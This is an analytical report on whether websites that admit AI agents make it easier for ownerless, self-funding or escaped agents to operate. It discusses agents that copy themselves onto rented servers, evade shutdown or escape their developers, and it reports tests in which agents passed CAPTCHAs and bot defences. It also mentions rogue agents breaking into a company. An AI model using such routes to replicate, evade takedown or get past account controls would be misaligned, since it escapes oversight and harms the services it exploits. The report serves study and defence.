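# Does an agent-friendly web make it materially easier for ownerless AI agents to operate?

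## What an ownerless agent is and what an agent-friendly web changes

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal over many steps. It makes a plan, opens web pages, runs code, calls other services, checks the result and tries again. Most agents work for a person or a company, such as a traveller who wants flights booked or a firm that wants its support mail answered. If the agent does damage, others can bill, ban or sue that person or company. Websites spent years trying to keep automated visitors out, but many now let agents in because they bring customers. The agent-friendly web consists of the websites and services that knowingly let AI agents browse, sign up, pay or deploy software. The worry is that this access also helps ownerless agents, which work for nobody.

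An ownerless agent is an AI agent that no person or organisation controls or answers for. Someone can still be responsible for an agent that nobody controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes a population of copies that secures its own computing power, evades shutdown and outlives its task. Nobody oversees the copies, but their actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal systems do not recognise software as an actor and typically put liability on developers, deployers or operators. A court with enough time and evidence could therefore often identify someone responsible. A website has much less information: an account, a payment method and a connection. To the website, an agent is ownerless when nobody controls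 it and none of these leads to an accountable party, meaning a person or organisation that the website can identify and hold responsible.

An agent can become ownerless simply because its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) examines this case for agents on blockchains, the shared public ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. The paper is speculative design built around an invented technical standard from 2035, but little of its premise is invented. The agent holds its own wallet and pays for its own computing. If the owner dies, loses the keys or belongs to an online collective that has drifted apart, nothing on the ledger marks the change and the agent keeps trading. Roughly similar agents already exist. Those of Spore.fun, a project that began in 2024, hold wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and breed successors.

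Qu and colleagues also expect a few developers to deliberately release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments. Or an agent might escape. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders could detect a loss of control from public sources, models an agent that escapes its developer's control by copying out its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), through theft of the model, or through scheming. A stolen model is under the thief's control, so it becomes ownerless only if the thief also loses control of it.

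### Rogue, ownerless, self-sovereign

A rogue agent acts outside what its operator authorised, but someone may still be able to switch it off. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were rogue, but they weren't ownerless, because they ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout. A trading agent that keeps making the same permitted trades after its owner dies is ownerless but not rogue, while an escaped agent would be both.

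A fraudster's agent working under a stolen name is not ownerless, because it does what a hidden operator wants. Much of the experience with software that gets past websites' defenses comes from such operators. An ownerless agent can use their methods only to the extent that it can buy and apply them without human help.

Self-sovereignty requires more than lacking an owner. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human involvement. They give it four properties. Operational independence means it carries out tasks without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it can obtain and spend enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep running without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single provider can easily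 shut it down. Adaptive capability means it changes its methods when conditions change. An agent can have all four properties without choosing its own goals. The agents in the paper keep the objective a developer gave them, such as steady revenue, and change only how they pursue it.

The paper arranges the properties as a ladder of four levels. On the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the payment, and revoking the credentials ends the agent. The next level begins at break-even, where expected revenue over some period covers the cost of running:

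$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs are, in order, model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. An agent past this point can pay its bills but still stop running if one host suspends its account. At the third level, it overcomes that weakness by bringing new copies online faster than others take them down ($\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$). The top level adds reliable self-modification.

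An ownerless agent need not satisfy either inequality. An agent running on a prepaid server after its owner's death is ownerless until the credit runs out. Conversely, an agent that funds and copies itself may still pay a share of its income to its developer, in which case there is somebody to pursue. Qu and colleagues sketch this arrangement among others.

They also concede that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026, largely because it is hard for an agent to earn enough to cover its costs. The evidence on earnings is thin. One developer reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and made about 200 dollars within a week. The company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or about 168 dollars for a week of continuous use. These figures describe different systems and come from interested parties,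 so they show only that breaking even is conceivable in some small, spammy niche. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of real freelance projects, a leading agent of the time completed 2.5 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but a stronger model would not by itself remove the other obstacles the paper describes, such as errors that pile up over long tasks and self-modification that breaks what used to work.

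### What the agent needs from others

Whatever its level, an ownerless agent runs on other people's property, starting with computing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for agents, compares computing power to food, because an agent cannot act without it and shutting off access ends the agent.

An agent can get access to a model in two ways. It can take its model's weights with it, about a terabyte for a large model, and find hardware powerful enough to run them, or it can leave the model where it is and pay a provider for each request. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, explains why paying a provider is so much easier. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, everything that distinguishes one agent from another fits in about 50 kilobytes of text files. In the post's example, a user tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps,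 the agent uses her login at a hosting company to rent a server, installs the free software, copies the text files across and starts the duplicate. Current models are well able to carry out these steps. But this agent can use a living customer's account, while an ownerless agent must either obtain such accounts itself or keep inherited ones active.

Of the things an owner provides, access to money is the one an ownerless agent can best replace. Banks want to know who their customer is, but a cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever holds the key. Spending the money is harder. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain-based agents, starts from the observation that centralised cloud providers require human payment methods, although Qu and colleagues name a few sellers of model access that already take cryptocurrency.

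The agent also needs accounts on the marketplaces or publishing sites where it earns money, and some way to reach people to find buyers or hire help. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for physical tasks. *Signals in the Noise* lists energy and buildings among the resources an escaped agent would accumulate, but renting a server includes the use of both.

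Account controls are the checks that a service makes before or during the use of an account. They include CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for software, along with phone verification, identity documents and payment checks. Practice varies a good deal between services, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Need | Usual supplier | Checks at sign-up | Checks during use |
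|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hosting companies, model providers | Email or phone confirmation, payment card, sometimes identity documents | Abuse monitoring, usage limits, suspension |
| Money | Banks and card companies, or a cryptocurrency wallet | Identity documents at a bank, none for the wallet itself | Fraud screening and frozen accounts; issuers of some coins can freeze them |
| Accounts for earning | Marketplaces, publishing sites, social networks | CAPTCHA, phone number, on some marketplaces identity documents | Behaviour monitoring, repeat verification, bans |
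| A way to reach people | Email, phone and messaging services | CAPTCHA, phone number | Sending limits, spam filters, user complaints |

These needs depend on one another. A phone number helps to open an email account, which helps to open a hosting account, and losing one can mean losing whatever depends on it. Reading a public web page requires no account, only a connection that the site does not block. An agent that inherits a dead owner's accounts skips the sign-up checks. It only has to pass the checks made during use and find another way to pay when the owner's card expires.

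### The human at a browser

Many of these controls were designed for a legitimate user who is a human at a browser. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a think tank's summary of a closed workshop in Washington, says that current authentication and logging are based on the premise that an identifiable human carries out each action online.

That premise contains two assumptions, that the visitor is human and that somebody could find this person again. CAPTCHAs test the first, as does fingerprinting, which recognises software by the technical and behavioural traits of its connection and browser. Phone numbers, cards and identity documents mostly test the second. When nearly every welcome visitor was a person, a site could use one kind of check in place of the other, because a person at a browser usually had a name, a bank account and something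 to lose. That substitution is unreliable when the visitor is an agent. A customer's shopping agent fails the test for being human even though it has an owner the site could trace, and if an ownerless agent passes, the site still has no owner to trace.

Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that CAPTCHAs and anomaly detection fall short when an agent's activity looks human and stays within normal patterns. Their white paper, written with funding from Microsoft, draws on interviews and workshops and does not measure how often this happens. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly argues that identity frameworks designed for humans fail systematically when they are extended to agents without structural changes.

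People were imitating human web users well before AI agents arrived. A residential proxy routes a program's traffic through home internet connections, so that traffic from a data centre appears to come from a household. An anti-detect browser hides signs of automation or makes many sessions look like different people. A hijacked account is a real customer's account that someone else has taken over, so it already has a history and has passed the checks required of the customer.

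### Three meanings of "agent-friendly"

The phrase "agent-friendly web" covers changes that affect these controls very differently. In the mildest, a site stops blocking visitors merely because they are software. This removes the test of humanity for page views but often leaves the other controls in place, since checkout still requires a card and an account still requires a phone number. An ownerless agent can then read, search and perhaps fill in forms without disguising itself as a human.

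A service can go further and let agents open accounts, buy things or deploy software through an interface made for programs. This directly addresses the needs in the table, but how much it helps ownerless agents depends on what the service requires. If an agent must present a customer's existing account or card, an accountable party remains on file, and an ownerless agent can get in only with stolen or inherited credentials. If a funded wallet is enough, the service need not have an accountable party on file. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop expected liability to determine what platforms require, with those that bear it demanding strict identification and detailed activity records from agents.

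A signed agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, and the site checks the signature against a published key. This lets the site tell agents apart and treat them differently, but by itself it removes no control. A valid signature proves possession of a key. Whether a person or firm is responsible for the key depends on what its publisher required. *AI Identity* adds that no signature can prove what an agent intends. Signing also doesn't cover the silent agent, which acts through an ordinary browser or customer session without identifying itself.

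### When a barrier counts as lower

Many features that help agents in general will do nothing for ownerless ones. A barrier is materially lower only if an ownerless agent can do something it could not do before, or can do what it already could much more cheaply or for longer before being removed. What it could do before includes anything possible with proxies, altered browsers and hijacked accounts. An ownerless agent that openly uses a site should therefore be compared with the same agent in disguise, because the honest agents that sites used to turn away were never the threat.

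In the inequalities from Qu and colleagues, easier access helps an agent by reducing its costs, particularly the waste from failed attempts, and slower removal helps by reducing the takedown rate. Whether the reduction is material depends on how close the agent was to breaking even. Suppose an agent earns 200 dollars a week, spends 168 on its model and spends another 60 on disguising itself with proxies, solved CAPTCHAs and replacement accounts (the disguise figures here are invented). It loses 28 dollars a week and will eventually stop. A friendlier web that halves the 60 leaves it 2 dollars ahead, so it can keep operating. If the disguise had cost only 5 dollars, the agent would have been 27 ahead from the start, and easier access would have changed very little.

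Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control by cloud companies, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence". That is plausible, but prevalence matters, because a control that stops most ownerless agents is useful even if it misses a few. A single agent that manages to open an account therefore does not show whether an agent-friendly web makes a material difference. Letting agents read a shop's prices is not a material change if the same agent could already read them cheaply through a proxy. Renting servers to any funded wallet is material if an ownerless agent previously could not get a comparable server, or could get one only at a much higher price or for a much shorter time.

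## The three arguments and what each predicts

Three arguments differ on whether admitting agents lowers barriers for ownerless ones. The cover argument is that legitimate agents make automation a weak sign of abuse, so sites relax their checks. The separation argument is that most legitimate agents will identify themselves, which makes the rest more suspect. The substitution argument is that an agent takes the easiest route available, so a new route matters only where it is easier than passing as human. Most people who have published these arguments had fraudsters in mind, whose bots have an operator, so applying the arguments to ownerless agents takes some care.

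### Cover

Written out in full, the cover argument has four premises:

1. Sites treat signs of automation as evidence of abuse, because most of the automation they recognised used to be abusive.
2. As legitimate agents arrive, more of the recognisable automation is harmless, so the same signs become weaker evidence.
3. Turning away customers' agents costs sites money, so they respond by relaxing their checks.
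4. An ownerless agent shows the same signs as a customer's agent.

If all four hold, ownerless agents get past checks that used to stop them.

Companies that sell bot detection make this case most often, and they profit from the worry. Kasada's *The AI Browser Revolution* warns that browsers with built-in AI "normalize" the behaviour that security systems exist to catch. Arkose Labs, introducing an interview with the trust-and-safety adviser Paul Rockwell, writes that agents break the assumption "that automation is the signal worth flagging". Kasada also reports that different AI models leave recognisably different patterns of timing and interaction. This weakens their case somewhat, because a site that can tell kinds of automation apart need not treat them all alike. But recognising the model doesn't show whether anybody owns the agent.

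Automation used to be good evidence of malice mainly on pages where visitors submit something. Sites traditionally limited good bots to read-only requests, according to researchers at the security company Radware cited in Security Boulevard's *Radware* (2025). A search engine's crawler could read the pages, but a program that filled in a form was probably malicious. A customer's agent now has to fill in forms to book a hotel. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* covers the same research and reports that malicious bots now pose as the agents of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which need permission to submit data.

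The word "cover" appears in TechRadar's *The invisible traffic problem*, which describes attackers using the names of trusted agents to get into sites that admit agents by name. That problem is narrower, because it arises only when a site accepts a name without proof, and a signature would largely fix it. Under the broader argument, an ownerless agent wouldn't need to lie. It could give no name and still benefit because so many harmless agents look like it.

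An invented example shows how quickly an automation flag can weaken as evidence of abuse. A website receives 1,000,000 sessions (continuous visits). Its detector flags 5,000 of them as automated, and 4,500 of those, or 90 per cent, are abusive. Blocking every flagged session turns away only 500 harmless ones. Customers' agents then add 100,000 harmless sessions, which the detector also flags as automated. Now 105,000 sessions are flagged, and the same 4,500, or 4.3 per cent, are abusive. Blocking every flagged session now turns away about 22 harmless sessions for every abusive one, even though the detector still recognises automation equally well and the amount of abuse hasn't changed.

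Whether the site should stop blocking depends on what the sessions are worth. Let $p$ be the share of flagged sessions that are abusive, $h$ the harm an abusive session does, and $v$ the value of a harmless one. Blocking pays as long as

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,v$$

When the flag is right 90 per cent of the time, blocking saves a site money if an abusive session costs more than a ninth of what a harmless one brings in. When the flag is right 4.3 per cent of the time, an abusive session has to cost more than about 22 times what a harmless one brings in. At that rate, a shop that earns 2 dollars from the average harmless agent visit and loses 20 to the average abusive one would stop blocking, but a hosting company that earns the same 2 dollars and loses 500 when an abuser runs up a computing bill would continue. Sites therefore have most reason to relax blocking where abuse costs them little, such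 as on pages that list prices. But an ownerless agent needs computing power most, and abuse of computing power tends to be expensive for the site.

Abuse never made up 90 per cent of automated traffic across the web as a whole. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, cites reports that bots made up 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024 and that up to 37 per cent of bot traffic was malicious. The invented 90 per cent figure is more plausible for a sign-up form or a checkout, which read-only crawlers did not need to use.

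The premise that sites will relax is the most doubtful of the four. *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over*, by the research firm Forrester, says that sites lose customers if they block too much and invite fraud if they let in the wrong automation. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, expects some of the traffic that sites now class as bad or unverified to need more nuanced treatment, but it also calls for better identification. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a study of how web agents differ from other automation, says that some administrators may want to let an agent book a train ticket while still restricting other bots. These sites would be trying to sort automation, not dropping their checks for everybody, so an ownerless agent would benefit only if sites treated it like the customers' agents.

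Sites could also become stricter. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), a proposal to redesign the web around agents, describes blocking all non-human access as the default for sites that cannot tell a subscriber's assistant from a malicious scraper. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, agrees in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that present measures will become less effective on their own as the line between bots and people blurs. But it expects sites to respond by requiring an account to see any content, or by tying access to a stable identifier. Srinivasan's *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (2026) calls more paywalls and logins the rational response when platforms can't tell good agents from bad ones.

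If Cloudflare and Srinivasan are right, the weakening of the automation flag has the opposite effect to the one the cover argument predicts, because an ownerless agent would meet account controls on pages it can now read freely. They are thinking largely of publishers, who lose advertising revenue when an agent reads a page and nobody sees the advertisements. Shops have more reason to let agents in, because agents buy things.

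### Separation

The separation argument starts from the same influx of legitimate agents but assumes that most will identify themselves, because verified agents get through faster. As they do, abuse makes up more of the remaining anonymous automation, so sites can treat it harshly without losing many customers. An ownerless agent has nobody to name, so it has to stay anonymous, and access becomes harder and more expensive for it.

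Crawlbase (2026) writes that as legitimate automation moves to signing, the unsigned population "looks more uniformly suspicious" to detection systems. Crawlbase sells access to websites through residential proxies, so it benefits when customers believe that collecting pages on their own is getting harder.

The idea of trading identification for access is a few years old. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggested letting AI systems skip CAPTCHAs in exchange for presenting an ID, which services could use to track and discourage abuse. For financial transactions, it proposed that services slow down AI systems without an ID but still serve them. Edge already offers a stricter version in a service that scores how human a visitor seems. Its documentation, *verified agents*, says the company will treat anonymous automation "aggressively" whatever policy a site chooses for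 verified agents. The sample code sends verified agents to an interface made for programs, admits visitors who score as human and blocks the rest.

In the invented example, the result depends heavily on how many of the new agents sign. In the table, the abusers and the 500 original harmless bots are assumed not to sign.

| Share of new agent sessions that carry a signature | Unsigned sessions flagged | Abusive sessions among them | Flag is right | Harmless sessions turned away per abusive one |
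|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105,000 | 4,500 | 4.3% | 22.3 |
| Half | 55,000 | 4,500 | 8.2% | 11.2 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 6,000 | 4,500 | 75% | 0.3 |

If half the agent sessions carry signatures, the other 50,000 still far outnumber the 4,500 abusive ones. The flag isn't right even half the time until 96 per cent of agent sessions are signed. Partial adoption achieves little, and a single popular agent that doesn't sign could keep the flag unreliable. Even at 99 per cent, the flag is less reliable than the 90 per cent it achieved before the agents came. To beat that, nearly all the new agents would have to sign, along with some of the 500 older bots. On these numbers, separation mostly repairs the damage described in the cover argument.

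It also matters who is allowed to sign. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a September 2026 newsletter essay about agents that pay their own way, proposes a persistent identifier for every agent, including those with no human user. Services could then blacklist agents that commit crimes and freeze their assets, while continuing to trade with agents that obey the law. The essay argues that a complete ban on ownerless agents would shut them out of legitimate work and push them towards crime. Under this scheme, the verified lane would deliberately include lawful ownerless agents. They would still face limits on some services, such as buying real estate, and anonymous accounts with access to large-scale computing would not be allowed. A site that wants to keep out every ownerless agent would have to require an accountable party as well as an identifier.

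### People in the anonymous lane

A service that deals only with agents can require an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on technical systems for managing agents, acknowledges that services with other kinds of visitor may find this harder. An ordinary website is in that position because nearly all of its human visitors are anonymous too.

The 45 per cent in the table depends on a detector having already picked out 10,000 automated sessions from more than a million. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the detector misses another 20,000 abusive sessions because the agents and bots behind them pass as human. If 95 per cent of the new agent sessions carry signatures, 1,005,000 sessions remain in the anonymous lane, and 24,500 of them are abusive. That is 2.4 per cent, almost the same share as before any legitimate agents arrived. Signatures therefore make the remaining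 automation more suspect only after something else has separated it from human traffic.

Neither cover nor separation affects the 20,000 hidden sessions. They were getting in while the flag was reliable, so their access doesn't change when the flag becomes unreliable or when signatures make it useful again. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, expects bad agents to follow the same steps on a website as ordinary customers, and warns that relying only on agents that identify themselves would leave a large gap.

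To isolate a hidden agent, a site needs either better detection or some proof from people. Choudhary (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, argues that sites create part of the detection problem by sorting visitors only into humans and bots. On a controlled benchmark, adding a separate category for AI agents ended the confusion this causes, so a site need not rely on one automation flag, at least while agents leave recognisable traces. Those traces came from the software that operated the browser, and an agent that uses a browser in some other way might not leave them. *Signals in the Noise* rates inhuman pacing as a weak sign of an agent because agents can easily mimic people, so slow, irregular activity is not good evidence that a visitor is human. It rates traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models as a better sign, but an ordinary website can't see that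 traffic.

Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report from Cloudflare's data that behaviour often shifts from human to agent and back within a session, as when a shopper browses a store and hands the checkout to an assistant. A site that blocks every visitor who starts to act like a program mid-session would lose these shoppers.

The alternative is to ask people for proof. Cloudflare favours anonymous credentials, which let a browser show that it passed an earlier check without revealing who is using it. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the company is working with browser makers on a way to distinguish authorised agents from abusive bots without sacrificing privacy. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a similar draft system for bots, which would let a site recognise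 wanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender.

Suppose 90 per cent of the harmless human-looking sessions in the example carried such a proof and no abusive session did. Then 127,500 sessions would have neither a proof nor a signature, and 19 per cent of them would be abusive. That is a big improvement on 2.4 per cent, but blocking them all would still block about four harmless sessions for every abusive one. Cloudflare itself warns that some forms of proof would exclude people with older devices. The assumption that no abuser gets a proof is also optimistic, since a hijacked account or device might come with one. And because the proof hides its holder's identity, a site that accepts it can limit how much a visitor does but has nobody to hold responsible. An ownerless agent that obtained a proof would get the same access as any other visitor.

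### Substitution

How many ownerless agents would pass as human depends on how hard it is to do so. The substitution argument assumes that an agent can compare the routes into a service and will take the easiest one that works. A new route then helps the agent only to the extent that it is easier than the routes the agent already has. If the new route is harder than passing as human, it makes no difference, however friendly it is to agents in general.

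*While anti-bot vendors talk about AI agents*, by Castle, a company that sells fraud protection, applies this reasoning to criminals. Someone who wants to try stolen passwords on 50,000 accounts is unlikely to ask a consumer AI browser to log in to each one. Castle expects them to build a bot, as they did before. AI helps them write and maintain it, but what visits the website is usually still an ordinary bot.

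An ownerless agent may lack a fraudster's skills and money. Castle observes that AI makes bots easier to build, which suggests that a capable agent might manage alone, and Kasada describes a test in which a language model got past several kinds of CAPTCHA with only plain-language instructions. But Qu and colleagues count identity checks, CAPTCHAs and bans as a significant barrier to long-term autonomous operation. These claims may be compatible, because a fraudster can profit from an account that lasts an afternoon, while an agent that lives off its earnings may need one for months and would have to keep its access after getting in.

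A fair comparison therefore has to spread the cost of getting in over the time the agent stays:

$$c = \frac{\text{cost of getting in}}{\text{weeks before removal}} + \text{weekly running cost}$$

If $c_{\text{human}}$ is the weekly cost of passing as human and $c_{\text{agent}}$ is the weekly cost of entering openly as an agent, the new route saves the agent $c_{\text{human}} - c_{\text{agent}}$ a week when that is positive, and nothing otherwise. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a disguised account costs 12 dollars to set up, lasts four weeks and needs 3 dollars a week in proxies, or 6 dollars a week in total. An account opened through an agent-friendly sign-up costs 2 dollars, needs no disguise and lasts a week, so the agent saves 4 dollars a week by entering openly. But if the service spots and removes abusive accounts within a day, the open route costs 14 dollars a week and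 the agent is better off pretending to be human. Fast removal can therefore make an easy sign-up useless to an ownerless agent, even if the service adds no checks at sign-up.

How much the new route helps an ownerless agent depends partly on what it requires. An agent that must still steal or inherit a card avoids only the work of looking human, while one that needs only a funded wallet may avoid nearly all the work of getting in. Some agents may also be unable to pass as human with the resources they have, and an open route would give them access they couldn't otherwise get. So even if a skilled fraudster can easily pass as human, the route isn't necessarily harmless.

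Substitution is also only a partial answer to the cover argument. It deals well with the claim that agents gain a new way in, but the cover argument also includes sites relaxing old checks. If a site drops its CAPTCHA because too many customers' agents fail it, passing as human also becomes easier. Because both routes improve, comparing them with each other doesn't capture the gain. Measuring it would require comparing the agent's total costs before and after the change with what it earns.

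### What would count for and against

Each argument predicts something that observers could check, although no single measurement would settle all three.

| Argument | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Sites that admit agents relax checks on unidentified automation, and accounts with no accountable party then become easier to open or last longer | Sites keep or tighten those checks as agent traffic grows, or relax them only for agents that prove who stands behind them |
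| Separation | Most legitimate agents sign, sites treat unsigned automation more harshly, and agents without an accountable party fail more often or last less time | Many legitimate agents don't sign, sites can't tell unsigned agents from people, or ownerless agents get signatures easily |
| Substitution | Disguise is cheap and lasts, and agents that could enter openly still pass as human or use stolen accounts | The open route is much cheaper per week of use, or admits agents that couldn't manage a disguise |

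Castle suggests outcomes a site can count, such as fraudulent accounts, stolen-password attempts that reach the login page and hours staff spend cleaning up. An increase in these after a site admits agents would not be enough to support the cover argument, because better bots written with AI's help would produce the same increase, and Castle thinks that is already happening. The evidence would have to show that the abuse came through the checks the site relaxed, ideally by comparing the site with similar ones that left their checks alone.

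Such counts are also of little use for studying ownerless agents that behave well. An agent that pays its hosting bill and attacks nobody isn't counted as abuse, no matter how little control anyone has over it. To find out whether it has become easier for such agents to operate, one would have to check whether services know who is behind the accounts they open, and how long accounts last when nobody is behind them.

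The clearest test would be a service that opens a sign-up for agents while keeping its ordinary one. If ownerless agents could already disguise themselves easily, substitution predicts that the number able to keep an account would barely change. If the number rose sharply because the new sign-up accepts any funded wallet, that would count against substitution, but it wouldn't by itself support cover, since the service would have created an easier route without being misled. If the new sign-up requires an accountable party and the service then tightens the ordinary one, separation predicts that the number would fall, though only slightly if most ownerless agents using the ordinary sign-up already pass as human.

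## Controlled tests of whether sites can recognise agents and whether agents can obtain accounts

The substitution argument assumes that agents can already get into websites that do nothing to accommodate them. In 2026 several research groups tested part of this assumption by building websites and sending AI agents to them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, had already tested whether agents could obtain the accounts and computing power needed to run on their own. Agents did much better at entering websites than at passing identity checks.

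### Nine defences and twelve tools

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, a study led from Inria, France's national research institute for computing, covered the widest range of defences. Early in 2026 the researchers ran nine test websites, each behind a different defence or combination of defences, and a tenth with no protection. They sent 12 tools to these sites. Three were simple programs that download pages, three were standard kits for scripting a browser, and six were AI agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Browser Use, Skyvern and Crawl4AI. To succeed, an agent had to submit a short form containing a code that changed with every visit, so a stored copy of the page would not work. Crawl4AI, which is built for collecting pages, only had to retrieve the code.

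The researchers began 1,449 visits and analysed 1,383. Cloudflare's systems stopped 61 of the other 66 before they reached the test servers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* gives results for 16 agent set-ups because the team ran most of the agents with more than one model or setting. The table shows how many set-ups got through each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Conventional tools that got through (of 6) | Agent set-ups that got through (of 16) |
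|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | 5 | 16 |
| Name filter | Blocks software that announces a listed name | 5 | 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores each visitor without showing a puzzle | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo | Sets a CAPTCHA | 0 | 4 |
| Anubis | Makes the browser do a calculation | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | Checks the browser in the background | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | Blocks known AI bots and suspicious traffic | 6 | 13 |
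| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis | Combination | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free blocking | Combination | 0 | 10 |

Three agent set-ups passed every test: OpenClaw with both of the models tried, and Claude for Chrome with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 found the right spot on the Prosopo challenge but failed to click it. None of the conventional tools got past Prosopo, Turnstile or either combination. Those tools need someone to write a script for each challenge, while an agent can look at the page and work out what to do. This difference may not matter much to a fraudster, who can pay a programmer to adapt the script, but it matters more to an ownerless agent, which has nobody to repair its scripts.

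Some of the results depended more on the visitor's address than on its behaviour. Cloudflare's free blocking let in all six conventional tools, even though some of them announced that they were automated. The researchers concluded from their logs that it blocked only traffic from known data centres, and their own traffic came from university addresses with good reputations. An ownerless agent on a rented server would usually connect from a data centre, so it would probably find entry harder than these tests suggest, unless it paid for a residential proxy. Browser Use and Skyvern already use such proxies for their customers' cloud agents, and an address-reputation service classed only 1 or 2 per cent of the addresses they used as data-centre addresses. A home address is therefore weak evidence that a visitor is human, since legitimate agents use home addresses too.

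### Getting through is different from looking human

An agent can get through a defence without resembling a person. A CAPTCHA lets in any agent that solves it, however strange the agent's browser looks. A scoring system weighs the visitor's traits, but the site has to choose a cut-off that doesn't turn away too many customers. The Inria researchers had an easier task than either kind of defence because they had kept the technical details of each visit, knew which tool had made it, and would lose no customers if they got one wrong.

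The researchers used these records to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, to recognise human visits and name the tool behind the others. They left out the simple downloaders, trained the classifier on 80 per cent of the remaining visits and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. The classifier was right 60 per cent of the time using only the network address and its provider, and 45 per cent using only the pattern of the encrypted connection. Browser traits such as screen size and permission settings raised its accuracy to 93 per cent, and all the traits together raised it to 99.3 per cent. Even the agents that had passed every defence could be told apart from people and from one another.

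Stealth features often made agents easier to spot. Browser Use got through reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free blocking in its ordinary cloud mode but failed both in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode got past Cloudflare's blocking, which had stopped the ordinary version, but failed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, which the ordinary version had passed. Altering one trait can make it contradict another. Crawl4AI, for example, reported an older browser version than the one it was running. Browser Use's stealth mode also connected from data centres with poor reputations, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had intended this. These disguises were flawed, so the results don't show that a careful one would fail.

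The 99.3 per cent figure also applies only to the laboratory conditions. All the human visits came from two Linux laptops with the same processor, running Chrome or Firefox. The agents that run on a user's own machine used the same laptops, so the classifier can't have separated those agents from people by hardware alone. But a real site has visitors with phones, old tablets, screen readers and privacy extensions, and the study can't show how many of them the classifier would mistake for agents. The training and test visits came from the same tools, mostly in their default settings, so the classifier was recognising software it had been trained on. It could recognise an ownerless agent running an unmodified popular program in this way, but might miss one that had rewritten its software.

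### Typing, scrolling and moving the mouse

*FP-Agent* (May 2026) included a more varied group of people, 56 students who used their own computers to book a flight, shop and reply in a forum on a test website. It compared their 546 runs with 1,000 runs by each of seven agents, recording 418 browser traits and 50 behavioural traits.

The study measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or makes false identifications. Browser traits alone scored 0.82, behaviour alone scored 0.999, and the two together scored 1. The errors with browser traits came mainly from confusing agents with each other, because three of them produced identical traits when they ran on the same Mac. Those errors matter less if a site only needs to distinguish agents from people. Behaviour made that distinction clearer. For instance, people moved the pointer across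 the page, while agents jumped straight to what they clicked.

The behavioural traits were less reliable on an unfamiliar task. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits kept it above 0.93. A site would therefore do best to train a detector on its own pages. It would also need to observe each visitor for a while, since accuracy with both kinds of trait levelled off after about a minute of activity. An agent that reads one page may leave before then, but one that keeps an account for weeks gives the site much more activity to analyse.

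Choudhary, who argues for a separate agent category, tested a single agent, Claude, operating Chrome through one automation tool in 1,025 sessions. The human data were recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, and the conventional bot data were synthetic. Four detectors trained only to separate humans from bots misclassified 39, 35, 30 and 0 per cent of the agent sessions as human, so whether an agent is detectable depends partly on the detector. The detector with no misses relied on traits that happened to be absent from these sessions, and Choudhary considers it brittle. With a separate category for agents, the detectors caught every session, even when the agent replayed recorded human mouse movements. Two behavioural measurements were enough to identify the agent.

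*AgentShield* (Ali, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses forms that change while the visitor fills them in, which reveals differences in movement, key presses and reaction times. The study also tested agents instructed to imitate people, but left fully custom-built agents for later work. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) cites *AgentShield* among the studies showing that existing agents behave in detectably different ways.

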